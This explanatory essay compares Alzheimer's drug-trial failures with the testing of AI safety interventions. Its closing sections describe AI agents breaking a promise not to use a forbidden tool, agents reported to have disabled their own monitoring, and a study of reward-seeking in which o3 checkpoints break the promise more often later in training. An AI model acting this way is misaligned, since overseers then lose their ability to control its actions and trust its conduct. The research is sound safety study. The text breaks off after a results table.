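# Why Alzheimer's drug trials fail, and whether AI safety interventions face the same failures

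## How drugs and AI safety interventions are tested

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia. Almost every drug tested against it has failed. The recorded reasons include wrong doses, wrong targets, participants who did not have the disease, treatment that came too late, and poor understanding of the disease itself. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) likewise need to show that their safety interventions work. A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to reduce harmful behaviour. If the two kinds of testing are similar enough, the reasons Alzheimer's drugs failed can be used as a checklist for judging safety interventions.

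### Alzheimer's disease and its drugs

Alzheimer's disease usually begins after 65, with trouble remembering recent events. Over some years, people lose language, orientation and the ability to look after themselves. About 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over live with the disease, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV, 2026), whose researchers help compile a yearly count of Alzheimer's trials. The 2026 count was 192 trials of 158 drugs.

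The brains of people with Alzheimer's contain two kinds of protein deposit. Amyloid, a protein fragment, collects in plaques between the nerve cells and disrupts their communication. Another protein, tau, forms tangles inside the cells, and the caption to NIH's *Illustration of nerve cells with plaques and tangles* links these tangles to cell death. Amyloid starts to build up as much as 20 years before the first symptoms (Cummings et al., 2018, *Clinical Trials for Disease-Modifying Therapies in Alzheimer's Disease*). The causes of the disease remain poorly understood, including how much of the decline either deposit causes.

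*Navigating Treatment Options*, the Alzheimer's Association's guide for patients, describes two groups of drugs on the market. Older drugs ease symptoms for a limited time while brain cells continue to die. Newer drugs change the course of the disease by slowing the decline, though they do not stop it. The two that the guide lists, lecanemab and donanemab, are antibodies against amyloid. Patients receive them only in the early stages of the disease, by infusion every two weeks for lecanemab and every four for donanemab. Researchers call such drugs disease-modifying, a term that Cummings and colleagues reserve for drugs that produce an enduring change in the progression of the disease by interfering with the processes that kill nerve cells.

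A disease-modifying drug is hard to test because patients who take it still get worse. If the drug works, they get worse more slowly than they would have without it, and detecting that difference takes a long trial with many people.

### The three phases

Drug testing starts in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing a drug in people, a US developer must send its animal data and study plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency then has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research.

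In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months to learn what it does in the body and how much people can tolerate. In the usual procedure, as Cummings and colleagues describe it, the starting dose is a tenth of the highest dose that did no harm in the most sensitive animal species. Each new group of 8 to 12 volunteers then gets double the previous group's dose, except for the one in five who get a placebo. The volunteers are usually healthy, but researchers first test antibodies and vaccines in patients because these treatments can permanently alter the immune system. Ideally, Phase 1 establishes the maximum tolerated dose. If it does not, and the drug later fails, it may be hard to tell whether the drug doesn't work or the dose was too low.

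Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred people with the disease and last from a few months to two years. Researchers narrow the dose to one or two candidates and look for target engagement, which is evidence that the treatment reached and changed what it was designed to act on. For example, if a drug is designed to block an enzyme that helps make amyloid, but the enzyme stays as active as before, a failed trial doesn't show whether blocking the enzyme would help patients. Phase 2 trials are generally too small to show whether patients benefit.

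Phase 3 trials have 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years. A typical trial of a disease-modifying Alzheimer's drug runs for 18 to 24 months, with 600 to 1,000 people in each dose or placebo group. Cummings and colleagues derive this size from the smallest effect worth finding, which they take to be a slowing of decline of about 20%. For example, if untreated patients lost 2 points on some scale during the trial, treated patients would lose 1.6. Individual patients vary by much more than this 0.4-point difference, so only a large group can show it reliably.

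According to FDA figures for drugs of all kinds, about 70% get past Phase 1, about 33% of those get past Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get past Phase 3. This means 6 or 7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases. Alzheimer's drugs have had a far lower success rate.

### Controls, blinding and outcomes

A patient's condition can change, or seem to change, during a trial for reasons unrelated to the drug. The disease may speed up or slow down on its own. Patients may feel and perform better because they believe they are getting treatment, which is the placebo effect. Doctors may see improvement because they hope for it. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, gives these influences as the reason the law requires controlled trials.

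The standard trial design includes a control group that goes through the same period without the drug, so that any natural change in the disease shows up there too. Its members take a placebo, a dummy that looks like the real treatment, so that both groups have the same expectations. Investigators assign participants to the groups at random (randomisation), so doctors can't steer healthier patients towards the drug, and any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the investigators know who is getting the drug.

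Blinding can fail when participants or doctors guess who got the drug, often from its side effects. This is called functional unblinding. Anti-amyloid antibodies carry an obvious risk of it because they can cause ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities), a swelling or bleeding in the brain that shows up on scans. The FDA's draft gives functional unblinding as an example of how a randomised, placebo-controlled trial can fail to count as evidence, if unblinding was common and people's beliefs could sway the main measurement.

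A drug trial can measure clinical outcomes, surrogate outcomes, or both. A clinical outcome is something that matters to the patient, such as memory or daily functioning. Many Alzheimer's trials use the CDR-SB (Clinical Dementia Rating, Sum of Boxes), an 18-point scale of cognition and daily functioning on which higher scores are worse. A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for the clinical one, such as the amount of amyloid on a brain scan. Surrogates often respond sooner and allow more precise measurement, so trials can be shorter or smaller. But using one requires assuming that improving it helps the patient, and researchers have argued for years about whether that is true of amyloid. The FDA grants ordinary approval based on a surrogate only when earlier evidence has validated it. It can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict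 a benefit.

In 2026 the FDA, which makes the final decision on US drug approvals, began asking by default for one good trial plus supporting evidence instead of the customary two successful large trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials at the time, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They acknowledged that relying on one trial makes it more likely that a worthless drug will pass by luck. By the usual standard, that chance is 2.5% for one trial, or 250 in 10,000, and 2.5% of 2.5% for two independent trials, or about 6 in 10,000. They argued that biological evidence now makes up for the missing trial, and that a second trial adds little protection if it shares the first one's bad design. The law has allowed single-trial approvals since 1997, as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* notes,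 and in September 2026 the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a rigid default.

### Safety interventions and their usual tests

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers have several ways to reduce harmful behaviour, such as helping with a biological weapon, deceiving the user, or responding badly to someone in despair.

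Safety training changes the model itself, using further training with examples or rewards to make it more likely to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks or diverts anything that looks dangerous, without changing the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this approach to sell one underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

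Changing a model's instructions takes even less work. Most chat services put instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and the developer can rewrite them in an afternoon. When tests showed that Mythos 5 had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic mostly dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt in its chat service, and left fixing the model itself to later training. Finally, removing knowledge means keeping dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training text, or training a finished model until it can no longer reproduce what it learned from that material.

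To find out whether such a change has worked, developers usually begin with proxy benchmarks, which are fixed tests whose scores they take as a sign of how safely a model will behave in real use. A simple one might consist of several hundred harmful requests, scored by the share the model refuses. Developers compare scores before and after the intervention, or compare the new model with the last one. Anthropic made the second kind of comparison in its launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, in an automated assessment. The level was similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The company expected a similar level for Fable 5 because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

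Such a comparison is useful to customers who want to know whether the new model is as safe as the old one, but it is weak evidence about any particular intervention, because successive models can differ in data, size and training all at once. Testing the same model with a single filter on and then off would be much closer to a drug trial.

Benchmarks can also detect side effects. The most common is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reported very low rates of it for Mythos 5 in the areas its usage policy covers. Filters can also block harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because of such false alarms, but still blocked work that could help make weapons as well as treatments, such as virology and toxicology.

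After the benchmarks, developers use red-teaming, in which people or other AI models deliberately try to elicit harmful behavior. They may rephrase a forbidden request, wrap it in a story, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves less because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. Some developers also have outside groups test their models. Anthropic said that testing of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by METR, an independent evaluation group, was consistent with its own assessment.

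The developer then publishes a long report, commonly called a system card, and releases the model. Judging by Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for those models covers biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, hidden instructions and many other topics. Anthropic also publishes a separate argument about the overall danger. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. One stated limitation is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. These assessments can change. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

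### A working comparison

The table compares how drugs and AI safety interventions are tested. Each row pairs parts of the two procedures that seem alike, but the checks on targets, doses, test subjects and outcomes may show that they differ.

| | Alzheimer's drug | AI safety intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Object of treatment | A disease process in a person's brain | A tendency to harmful behaviour in a model, or in the service built around it |
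| Dose | Amount of drug, how often and for how long | Amount of safety training, strictness of a filter, wording of instructions, extent of the knowledge removed |
| Test subjects | Animals, then volunteers, then hundreds or thousands of patients | One model or a few versions of it, over many prompts |
| Measurements | Surrogate outcomes such as amyloid, and clinical outcomes such as the CDR-SB | Scores on proxy benchmarks and results of red-teaming; less often, harm in real use |
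| Who decides | A regulator such as the FDA | Usually the developer |

Some of the parallels between drug trials and AI safety tests already look weak. An AI developer can give the same thousand prompts to the same model with and without a filter. This is a cleaner control than medicine can offer, because no patient can both take a drug and go without it over the same 18 months. But a thousand prompts are a poor substitute for a thousand patients. Developers can learn a good deal about one model from them but very little about the next, which arrives quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. For an Alzheimer's drug, Phase 3 alone takes almost 51 months on average, according to Cummings and colleagues, and the molecule stays the same throughout.

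## What the 99.6 percent failure figure counts

People often say that 99.5% of Alzheimer's drugs fail. The nearest published source, *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014), gives a figure of 99.6%. Jeffrey Cummings, a neurologist who also leads the yearly count of Alzheimer's trials, told Neurology Reviews that before the paper, researchers were already talking about the high failure rate, and he thought there was probably a number for it. Readers have since downloaded the paper about 75,000 times, and it is nicknamed the "99% paper".

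### The sum

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register, for Alzheimer's trials registered from 2002 to 2012. They found 413 trials of 244 compounds. They excluded the 14 still in Phase 3, which might yet succeed, leaving 230. Only one of these, memantine, won approval in that time, in 2003. The other 229 count as failures, which is 99.6% of the 230.

A success rate based on a single success is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for 1 in 230, meaning the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.01% to 2.4%. The rate also depends on which years are counted. The FDA approved galantamine, another Alzheimer's drug, in 2001, so starting the count one year earlier would have added a second success and roughly doubled the success rate.

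### What counts as a failure

The 99.6% figure is the failure rate for compounds. Headlines such as Being Patient's *Alzheimer's Drug Trials Have Had a 99% Failure Rate* apply it to trials. But a trial can succeed even if the drug never reaches the market. A Phase 1 trial, for example, succeeds if it finds the highest dose people can tolerate. Cummings and his co-authors did not calculate what share of the 413 trials failed.

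They also counted many compounds as failures before testing had finished. They excluded only those in Phase 3, so a compound that was doing well in Phase 2 counted as a failure. Their method would count diranersen, a drug aimed at tau, as a failure today, before Phase 3 has shown whether it works. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reported interim Phase 2 results in which people on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38% less on the CDR-SB after 96 weeks than people who started on placebo.

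This flaw changes the failure rate only slightly. In February 2014 the register listed 72 compounds in Phase 1 or 2. Taking all 72 out of the 230 removes too many, since some started after 2012, but it still leaves only 1 success in 158, a failure rate of 99.4% instead of 99.6%.

The rates for the separate phases are harder to make sense of. Of the compounds in Phase 1, 28% also appeared in Phase 2. Of those in Phase 2, 8% went on to Phase 3. Of the 54 that had been in Phase 3 and were no longer there, one won approval, which Cummings and colleagues give as 1.8%. If every compound had to pass through all three phases in turn, its chance of approval would be:

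0.28 × 0.08 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%

That is a tenth of the 0.4% headline rate. The two rates differ because most compounds did not go through the phases in order, at least not on the register. Only 14 compounds moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3 during the decade, so at least 40 of the 54 in Phase 3 got there some other way. Rosiglitazone, for example, a diabetes drug, went through all three phases for diabetes and then straight into Phase 3 for Alzheimer's. Compounds still being tested also lower the phase rates. A compound that entered Phase 2 in 2011 had little chance of reaching Phase 3 by the end of 2012.

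Later writers have also applied the 99.6% to the wrong group of drugs. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, an opinion piece that also reviews 567 trials from 2010 to 2026, gives it as the failure rate for disease-modifying compounds. But 173 of the original 413 trials tested treatments for symptoms, and another 16 tested devices. Memantine, the one success, treats symptoms. None of the 146 disease-modifying compounds was approved. Cummings and his co-authors added to the confusion by writing that researchers had assessed 221 disease-modifying "agents", when 221 is the number of trials in their own table.

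The 2014 count also cannot explain why compounds failed, and it did not record which ones had reached their targets. The review *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* nevertheless cites it as an indication that target engagement alone may not help patients, which may be true.

### A second count

*Alzheimer's Disease: Key Insights from Two Decades of Clinical Trial Failures* (Kim et al., 2022) counted a compound as a failure only if it missed its efficacy target, side effects stopped its development, or there were reports that its developer had given up on it. The study started from 2,695 Alzheimer's trials on the same register and narrowed these to 543 Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials that had ended since 2004. It found 98 failures, 58 in Phase 2 and 40 in Phase 3, and two successes, a success rate of 2.0%. It left out about 50 Phase 2 compounds whose outcomes the researchers could not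 determine. If all of those failed, the rate is 1.3%.

Neither success lasted. The developers of the first drug, the anti-amyloid antibody aducanumab, stopped both Phase 3 trials early because an interim analysis predicted failure, then reported a benefit at the highest dose after analysing more of the data. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid, although its scientific advisers had almost unanimously recommended against approval. Biogen (2024) announced in January that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said that the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy, and that it had failed to find partners or outside funding.

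The other success was oligomannate, a drug made from seaweed. China approved it conditionally in 2019, based on one Phase 3 trial. Sceptics noticed that the placebo group had worsened unusually sharply, which would make any drug look good by comparison. The manufacturer, Green Valley, cancelled a global trial in 2022, and in August 2025 the Chinese regulator did not renew the approval, according to Fierce Pharma's *China did not renew approval of controversial Alzheimer's drug, regulator's records show*. The drug may return, since Bloomberg's *Fosun Pharma Inks Deal to Revive Botched China Alzheimer Drug* (2025) reported that another company was buying control of Green Valley and planned to restart the trials.

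*Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* records that the FDA approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much these drugs help patients, but counting both as successes and moving aducanumab and oligomannate to the failures gives a success rate of 2 in 102, which is still 2.0%. The real rate must be lower because this count leaves out every compound that has failed since 2021.

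| Count | Successes | Compounds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues: all compounds, 2002–2012, except those still in Phase 3 | 1 | 230 | 0.4% |
| The same, without any compound active in Phase 1 or 2 in early 2014 | 1 | 158 | 0.6% |
| Cummings and colleagues: disease-modifying compounds only | 0 | 146 | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues: Phases 2 and 3, 2004–2021 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
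| The same, with the 50 unknown compounds as failures | 2 | 150 | 1.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, with the four approvals brought up to date | 2 | 102 | 2.0% |

Drugs still in trials have neither failed nor succeeded yet, and their number has been growing. There were 94 in early 2014. According to UNLV, there were 127 in 2024, 138 in 2025 and 158 in 2026. About 73% of the 2026 drugs are meant to modify the disease, according to PharmaVoice (2026).

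### The comparison with cancer

Cummings and his co-authors compared their 0.4% success rate for Alzheimer's drugs with a rate of 19% for cancer drugs, which is more than 40 times higher. They took the 19% from a 2013 report by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development and did not count cancer compounds themselves. A fair comparison would apply their method to cancer drugs too, counting every unfinished compound in Phase 1 or 2 as a failure. This would probably lower the cancer figure, because 1,438 cancer trials were under way at the time, compared with 108 for Alzheimer's.

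Kim and colleagues make a closer comparison, between their 2.0% success rate for Alzheimer's drugs and 17.8% for drugs of all kinds in the same two phases. The difference is ninefold, though the years do not match exactly. The FDA's general figures imply that 8 to 10% of drugs get through Phases 2 and 3, which would make the difference four- or fivefold. Alzheimer's drugs do much worse than others in all of these comparisons, but the size of the gap depends on the method, and the fortyfold gap with cancer is the least reliable estimate.

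### Why the drugs failed, according to reviewers

Yiannopoulou, Anastasiou and colleagues (2019), in *Reasons for Failed Trials of Disease-Modifying Treatments for Alzheimer Disease*, list what they call the "most probable explanations" for the failures. Kim and colleagues give a longer list that overlaps with theirs. Five reasons stand out:

- **Late treatment.** By the time people have symptoms, the deposits have been forming for years, and a drug may come too late to prevent the damage.
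- **Wrong dose.** The developers of gantenerumab, an antibody against amyloid, said after a failed Phase 3 trial that their doses had been too low.
- **Wrong target.** Several drugs reduced amyloid, as intended, without improving patients' cognition.
- **Poor selection of participants.** Doctors wrongly diagnose Alzheimer's in about 15% of cases, yet 18 of 50 failed Phase 3 trials of disease-modifying drugs used no biological test to confirm that participants had it.
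- **Poor understanding of the disease.** Yiannopoulou and her co-authors consider this the main reason. It may also lie behind some of the others, since researchers who do not know what causes a disease can easily choose the wrong target or treat it at the wrong time.

These are mostly judgements made in hindsight, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They also say they cannot show that any of these factors caused a failure, so the trials may have failed simply because the compounds did not work.

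A single failure can also support several explanations. Bapineuzumab, another antibody, reduced amyloid without helping patients, which suggests that amyloid was the wrong target. Its developers suggested that they had treated people too late. Kim and colleagues also use the drug as an example of relying too heavily on a promising subgroup in an earlier trial. The failed trials alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a trial of earlier treatment or a different target might.

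Kim and colleagues' analysis also lacks a comparison group. They looked for faults in the programmes that failed, but a fault explains failure only if it is less common among the programmes that succeeded. With two successes, there is little to compare. Kim and colleagues note that the developers of aducanumab, one of the two, had not firmly established the right dose before Phase 3, which is one of the faults on the list.

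Some evidence about failure does not depend on hindsight. Cummings and his co-authors describe signs in a trial's own data that it could not have given a clear answer, such as a placebo group that did not decline, a drug already known to work that showed no effect, or measurements that varied too much. Developers also give reasons when they stop a trial early, and many of these are practical ones that reveal little about whether the drug works. *Bioavailability as Proof to Authorize the Clinical Testing of Neurodegenerative Drugs* lists the reasons given for stopping 109 Alzheimer's trials, including wrong doses, poor design, lack of money, slow recruitment and visits interrupted by COVID-19.

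### Why AI safety has no comparable figure

Cummings and his co-authors could count failures only because developers had to register their trials. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication. From 2007, US law required developers to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The number of newly registered Alzheimer's trials rose from 5 in 2002 to 72 in 2009, partly because developers registered trials that were already under way. Cummings estimates that about 15% of drugs are missing from the register.

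AI safety interventions have no such register. If a developer tries twenty versions of a filter and drops nineteen, it does not have to disclose the nineteen. Its system card describes the model it released, which uses the version that did best. Outsiders would see one success in one attempt rather than one in twenty.

A register would also need a rule for what counts as one attempt. Developers retrain filters and rewrite system prompts many times, and it is unclear whether each revision counts as a new intervention.

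AI safety interventions also have no agreed final outcome. For drugs, approval serves as one. It is imperfect, as aducanumab and oligomannate show, but a regulator outside the company decides on a known date. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to release an intervention, so a release shows only that the developer was satisfied. Success could instead mean a better score on a proxy benchmark, fewer successful attacks in red-teaming, or less harm in real use, and an intervention might achieve one of these without the others. Until developers record their attempts and agree on an outcome, nobody can use the 99.6% figure or any other to say whether safety interventions fail more or less often than Alzheimer's drugs.

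## Does the target cause the problem?

When reviewers say that an Alzheimer's drug had the wrong target, they may mean that the target does not cause the disease, so changing it does nothing for patients. Or they may mean that the target is a cause but acting on it fails anyway. The body may need the target for something else, or the disease may have reached a stage where it continues without its original cause. A developer whose target is not a cause needs another target, but if the target is a cause, a gentler drug or an earlier start might be enough.

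### The amyloid hypothesis

In 1992 the biologists John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of amyloid sets off Alzheimer's disease and leads to tangles, cell death and dementia. Of the 497 trials that Guth sorted by mechanism, 153 tested treatments aimed at amyloid.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is genetic, and *Unraveling the Gordian knot* (Restifo, 2021) describes how it accumulated. Enzymes cut amyloid from a larger protein, APP, whose gene lies on chromosome 21. People with Down syndrome have three copies of that chromosome, and those who reach middle age have abundant plaques and a high risk of early Alzheimer's. In 1991 researchers reported a family in which early Alzheimer's was inherited along with a mutation in the APP gene. In 1995 researchers traced the disease in other families to two more genes, PSEN1 and PSEN2,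 which encode parts of one of the enzymes that cut APP. Inheriting a mutation from one parent is enough to cause the disease, and mutations in each of the three genes increase production of the kinds of amyloid that clump together.

One variant of the APP gene, A673T, has the opposite effect. *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience* (Chmielewski, 2026) reports that carriers make less amyloid throughout their lives and have a lower risk of Alzheimer's. This is close to a controlled experiment on the amyloid hypothesis. The PSEN mutations are more ambiguous evidence, because the enzyme they alter also cuts many other proteins.

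The best-known objection is that many people have plaques but no dementia. Guth cites a 2013 study in which a third of people without dementia had as much amyloid and tau in their brains as Alzheimer's patients did. Plaques also correlate poorly with symptoms, and the number and location of tangles better indicate how far a patient has declined. Yet for more than two decades, American pathologists diagnosed the disease after death by counting plaques alone.

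Restifo mainly objects to generalizing from inherited Alzheimer's to the common form. Families with the mutations are very rare, and their members fall ill early. Drug developers assumed that the usual late-onset disease was a slower version of the same process. If it isn't, drugs against amyloid might work only in those families.

Defenders such as Chmielewski reply that amyloid starts the disease and tau does more of the later damage, which would explain why tau tangles match symptoms better than amyloid does. On this view, amyloid makes dementia more likely but not inevitable. Dennis Selkoe, a leading proponent of the hypothesis, has rejected the charge that careers and funding kept the field on amyloid. He argues that researchers converged on it because the evidence was good, citing the mutations and the slower decline of patients in antibody trials. Hardy and Higgins were more cautious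 than some of their followers, and they allowed in their 1992 paper that amyloid deposits can form in response to injured nerve cells.

Some people have plaques but no dementia, which refutes the idea that amyloid alone is enough to cause dementia within a normal lifetime. Those in the 2013 study also had plenty of tau, so their cases are as much of a problem for anyone who blames tau. Amyloid could still help start the disease, but this is hard to test with drugs because defenders of the idea can blame any failure on late treatment. The genetic evidence makes it likely that amyloid is a cause, at least of the inherited disease, but we can't infer much from it about whether lowering amyloid helps a 70-year-old who already has symptoms.

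### Blocking the enzymes that make amyloid

Two enzymes cut amyloid out of APP. Beta-secretase, or BACE, makes the first cut and gamma-secretase the second. Blocking either one should reduce amyloid production, and drug companies tried both.

Eli Lilly's semagacestat blocked gamma-secretase. Rachelle Doody and colleagues reported the results in *A Phase 3 Trial of Semagacestat for Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2013). The trial enrolled 1,537 people, and Lilly stopped it early because those on the drug were doing worse. On a 78-point scale of daily functioning, the placebo group lost 9.0 points over 76 weeks and the higher-dose group lost 12.6. People on the drug also had more infections and skin cancers. Gamma-secretase cuts a protein called Notch as well as APP, and cells in the skin, gut and immune system need Notch to develop properly. The trial showed that blocking gamma-secretase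 at these doses is harmful, but it could not show whether lowering amyloid helps.

BACE looked like a safer enzyme to block. Merck's BACE inhibitor, verubecestat, cut amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by roughly 60% at the lower dose and 80% at the higher, so it clearly acted on its target. Michael Egan and colleagues published two Phase 3 trials of it. In the first (2018), 1,958 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's were assigned to take the drug or a placebo for 78 weeks. In the second (2019), 1,454 people with memory problems but not yet dementia were to do the same for 104 weeks. Merck stopped both trials early.

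| Average worsening | Placebo | 12 mg | 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate disease, 70-point cognitive test, 78 weeks | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Before dementia, CDR-SB, 104 weeks | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.02 |

Among the earlier-stage patients, the high-dose group declined 28% more than the placebo group, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Late treatment could explain the drug's lack of benefit but not this greater decline.

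The most likely explanation is that the brain needs BACE for other things. Guth notes that the biologist Robert Vassar warned of this in 2014. Nerve cells use the enzyme to guide their growing fibres and maintain their connections. Two more BACE inhibitors entered Phase 3 after that warning, and people taking one of them, elenbecestat, had more adverse events than people on placebo. Restifo adds that another inhibitor, atabecestat, failed because of serious toxicity concerns. When several different molecules that block the same enzyme cause harm, blocking the enzyme is a more likely cause than a quirk of any one molecule.

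This doesn't settle whether amyloid is a cause of Alzheimer's. Lowering amyloid might have helped patients, with the benefit hidden by harm from reducing BACE activity. The 12 mg group is some evidence against that. Those patients did about as badly as the placebo group, so any hidden benefit from a 60% cut in amyloid must have been small over two years.

### Semaglutide and AL002

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, mimics the gut hormone GLP-1. Diabetes patients who took drugs in this class had developed dementia less often than others, and laboratory work suggested that the drugs protect nerve cells and reduce inflammation. Semaglutide's maker, Novo Nordisk, tested a daily pill in two Phase 3 trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* reports that researchers screened 9,981 people and randomised 3,808 who had early symptoms and confirmed amyloid.

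Semaglutide had no measurable benefit for patients in EVOKE or EVOKE+. *GLP-1 receptor agonists as potential disease-modifying agents in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* reports that after 104 weeks, CDR-SB scores in EVOKE had worsened by 2.3 points in both groups. In EVOKE+ they had worsened by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo. The trials were large enough to make a large benefit unlikely. In EVOKE the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.35 points in the drug's favour to 0.20 against it, so at best semaglutide slowed decline by about 15%. In EVOKE+ the best case was about 8%. Both are below the 20% that Cummings and colleagues treat as the smallest effect worth finding.

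Guth overstates the evidence by counting semaglutide among the drugs that failed "despite confirmed target engagement". After 12 weeks of treatment, the concentration of semaglutide in spinal fluid was less than 0.1% of its concentration in blood, according to *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's*. Yet by week 78 several markers of tau, and one of inflammation, had fallen in the spinal fluid, so the drug had some effect on the brain, perhaps indirectly. Mecca's 2026 editorial on the trials, *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development*, mentions signs of reduced inflammation outside the brain. The drug probably reached inflammation in the body, so the trials count against that as a target at this stage of the disease, but they hardly tested whether too little GLP-1 activity inside the brain is a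 cause.

The patient records that led to the trials were weak evidence of causation, because people who receive a newer diabetes drug may differ from those who don't in income, medical care or general health. Preventing dementia is also different from slowing it once it has begun.

Alector's antibody AL002 activates the receptor TREM2 on microglia, the brain's immune cells. People with certain variants of the TREM2 gene have a higher risk of Alzheimer's, which suggests that weak microglia contribute to the disease. AL002 did not help patients in INVOKE-2, a Phase 2 trial. Guth says the antibody engaged its target but had no effect on amyloid, tau or markers of dying nerve cells.

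Engagement here means little more than the antibody attaching to the receptor and changing it. In the first study in healthy volunteers, for example, spinal fluid levels of a fragment that the receptor sheds fell. Alector hoped that activated microglia would then contain or clear the plaques, but the plaques did not change. INVOKE-2 is good evidence that this antibody doesn't work. It is still unknown whether better-functioning microglia would help patients, because nobody has shown that the patients in the trial had them.

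### What makes a model misbehave

AI developers also have to guess at causes. Suppose an AI agent promises its supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, finds it can't finish the job without the tool, and uses it anyway. It may have misunderstood its instructions and thought finishing the job mattered more than keeping the promise. It may have learned in training to do whatever earns a high score. Or it may have a goal of its own, such as avoiding changes to itself, and finishing the job may serve that goal. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding but do little about the other two causes.

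Even the developer may not know which explanation is right. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour. OpenAI suggested the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The suspicion that models learn to chase scores comes from how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may start to work out what the grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example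 of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. Such a model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking, so a developer who looked only for cheating would find nothing wrong with it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing company Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the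 two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behavior. The first copy should be less honest than the second if the model follows its grader, and more honest if it follows the leadership.

They trained the belief into the model because a model that reads an odd claim about its grader in a prompt may disbelieve it or suspect a test. They described two parties because earlier attempts with only one had failed. A model that learned one party's taste tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

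To check the method, the researchers applied it to model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. They made three from the open model gpt-oss-120b: one tried to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The documents in this test were about harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. The method nearly always identified whom the model was trying to please. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its training, since it had learned its preference least well of the three. This is plausible, but a bias in the method towards graders would produce much the same result.

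They then used the task with the promise and the forbidden tool to test copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

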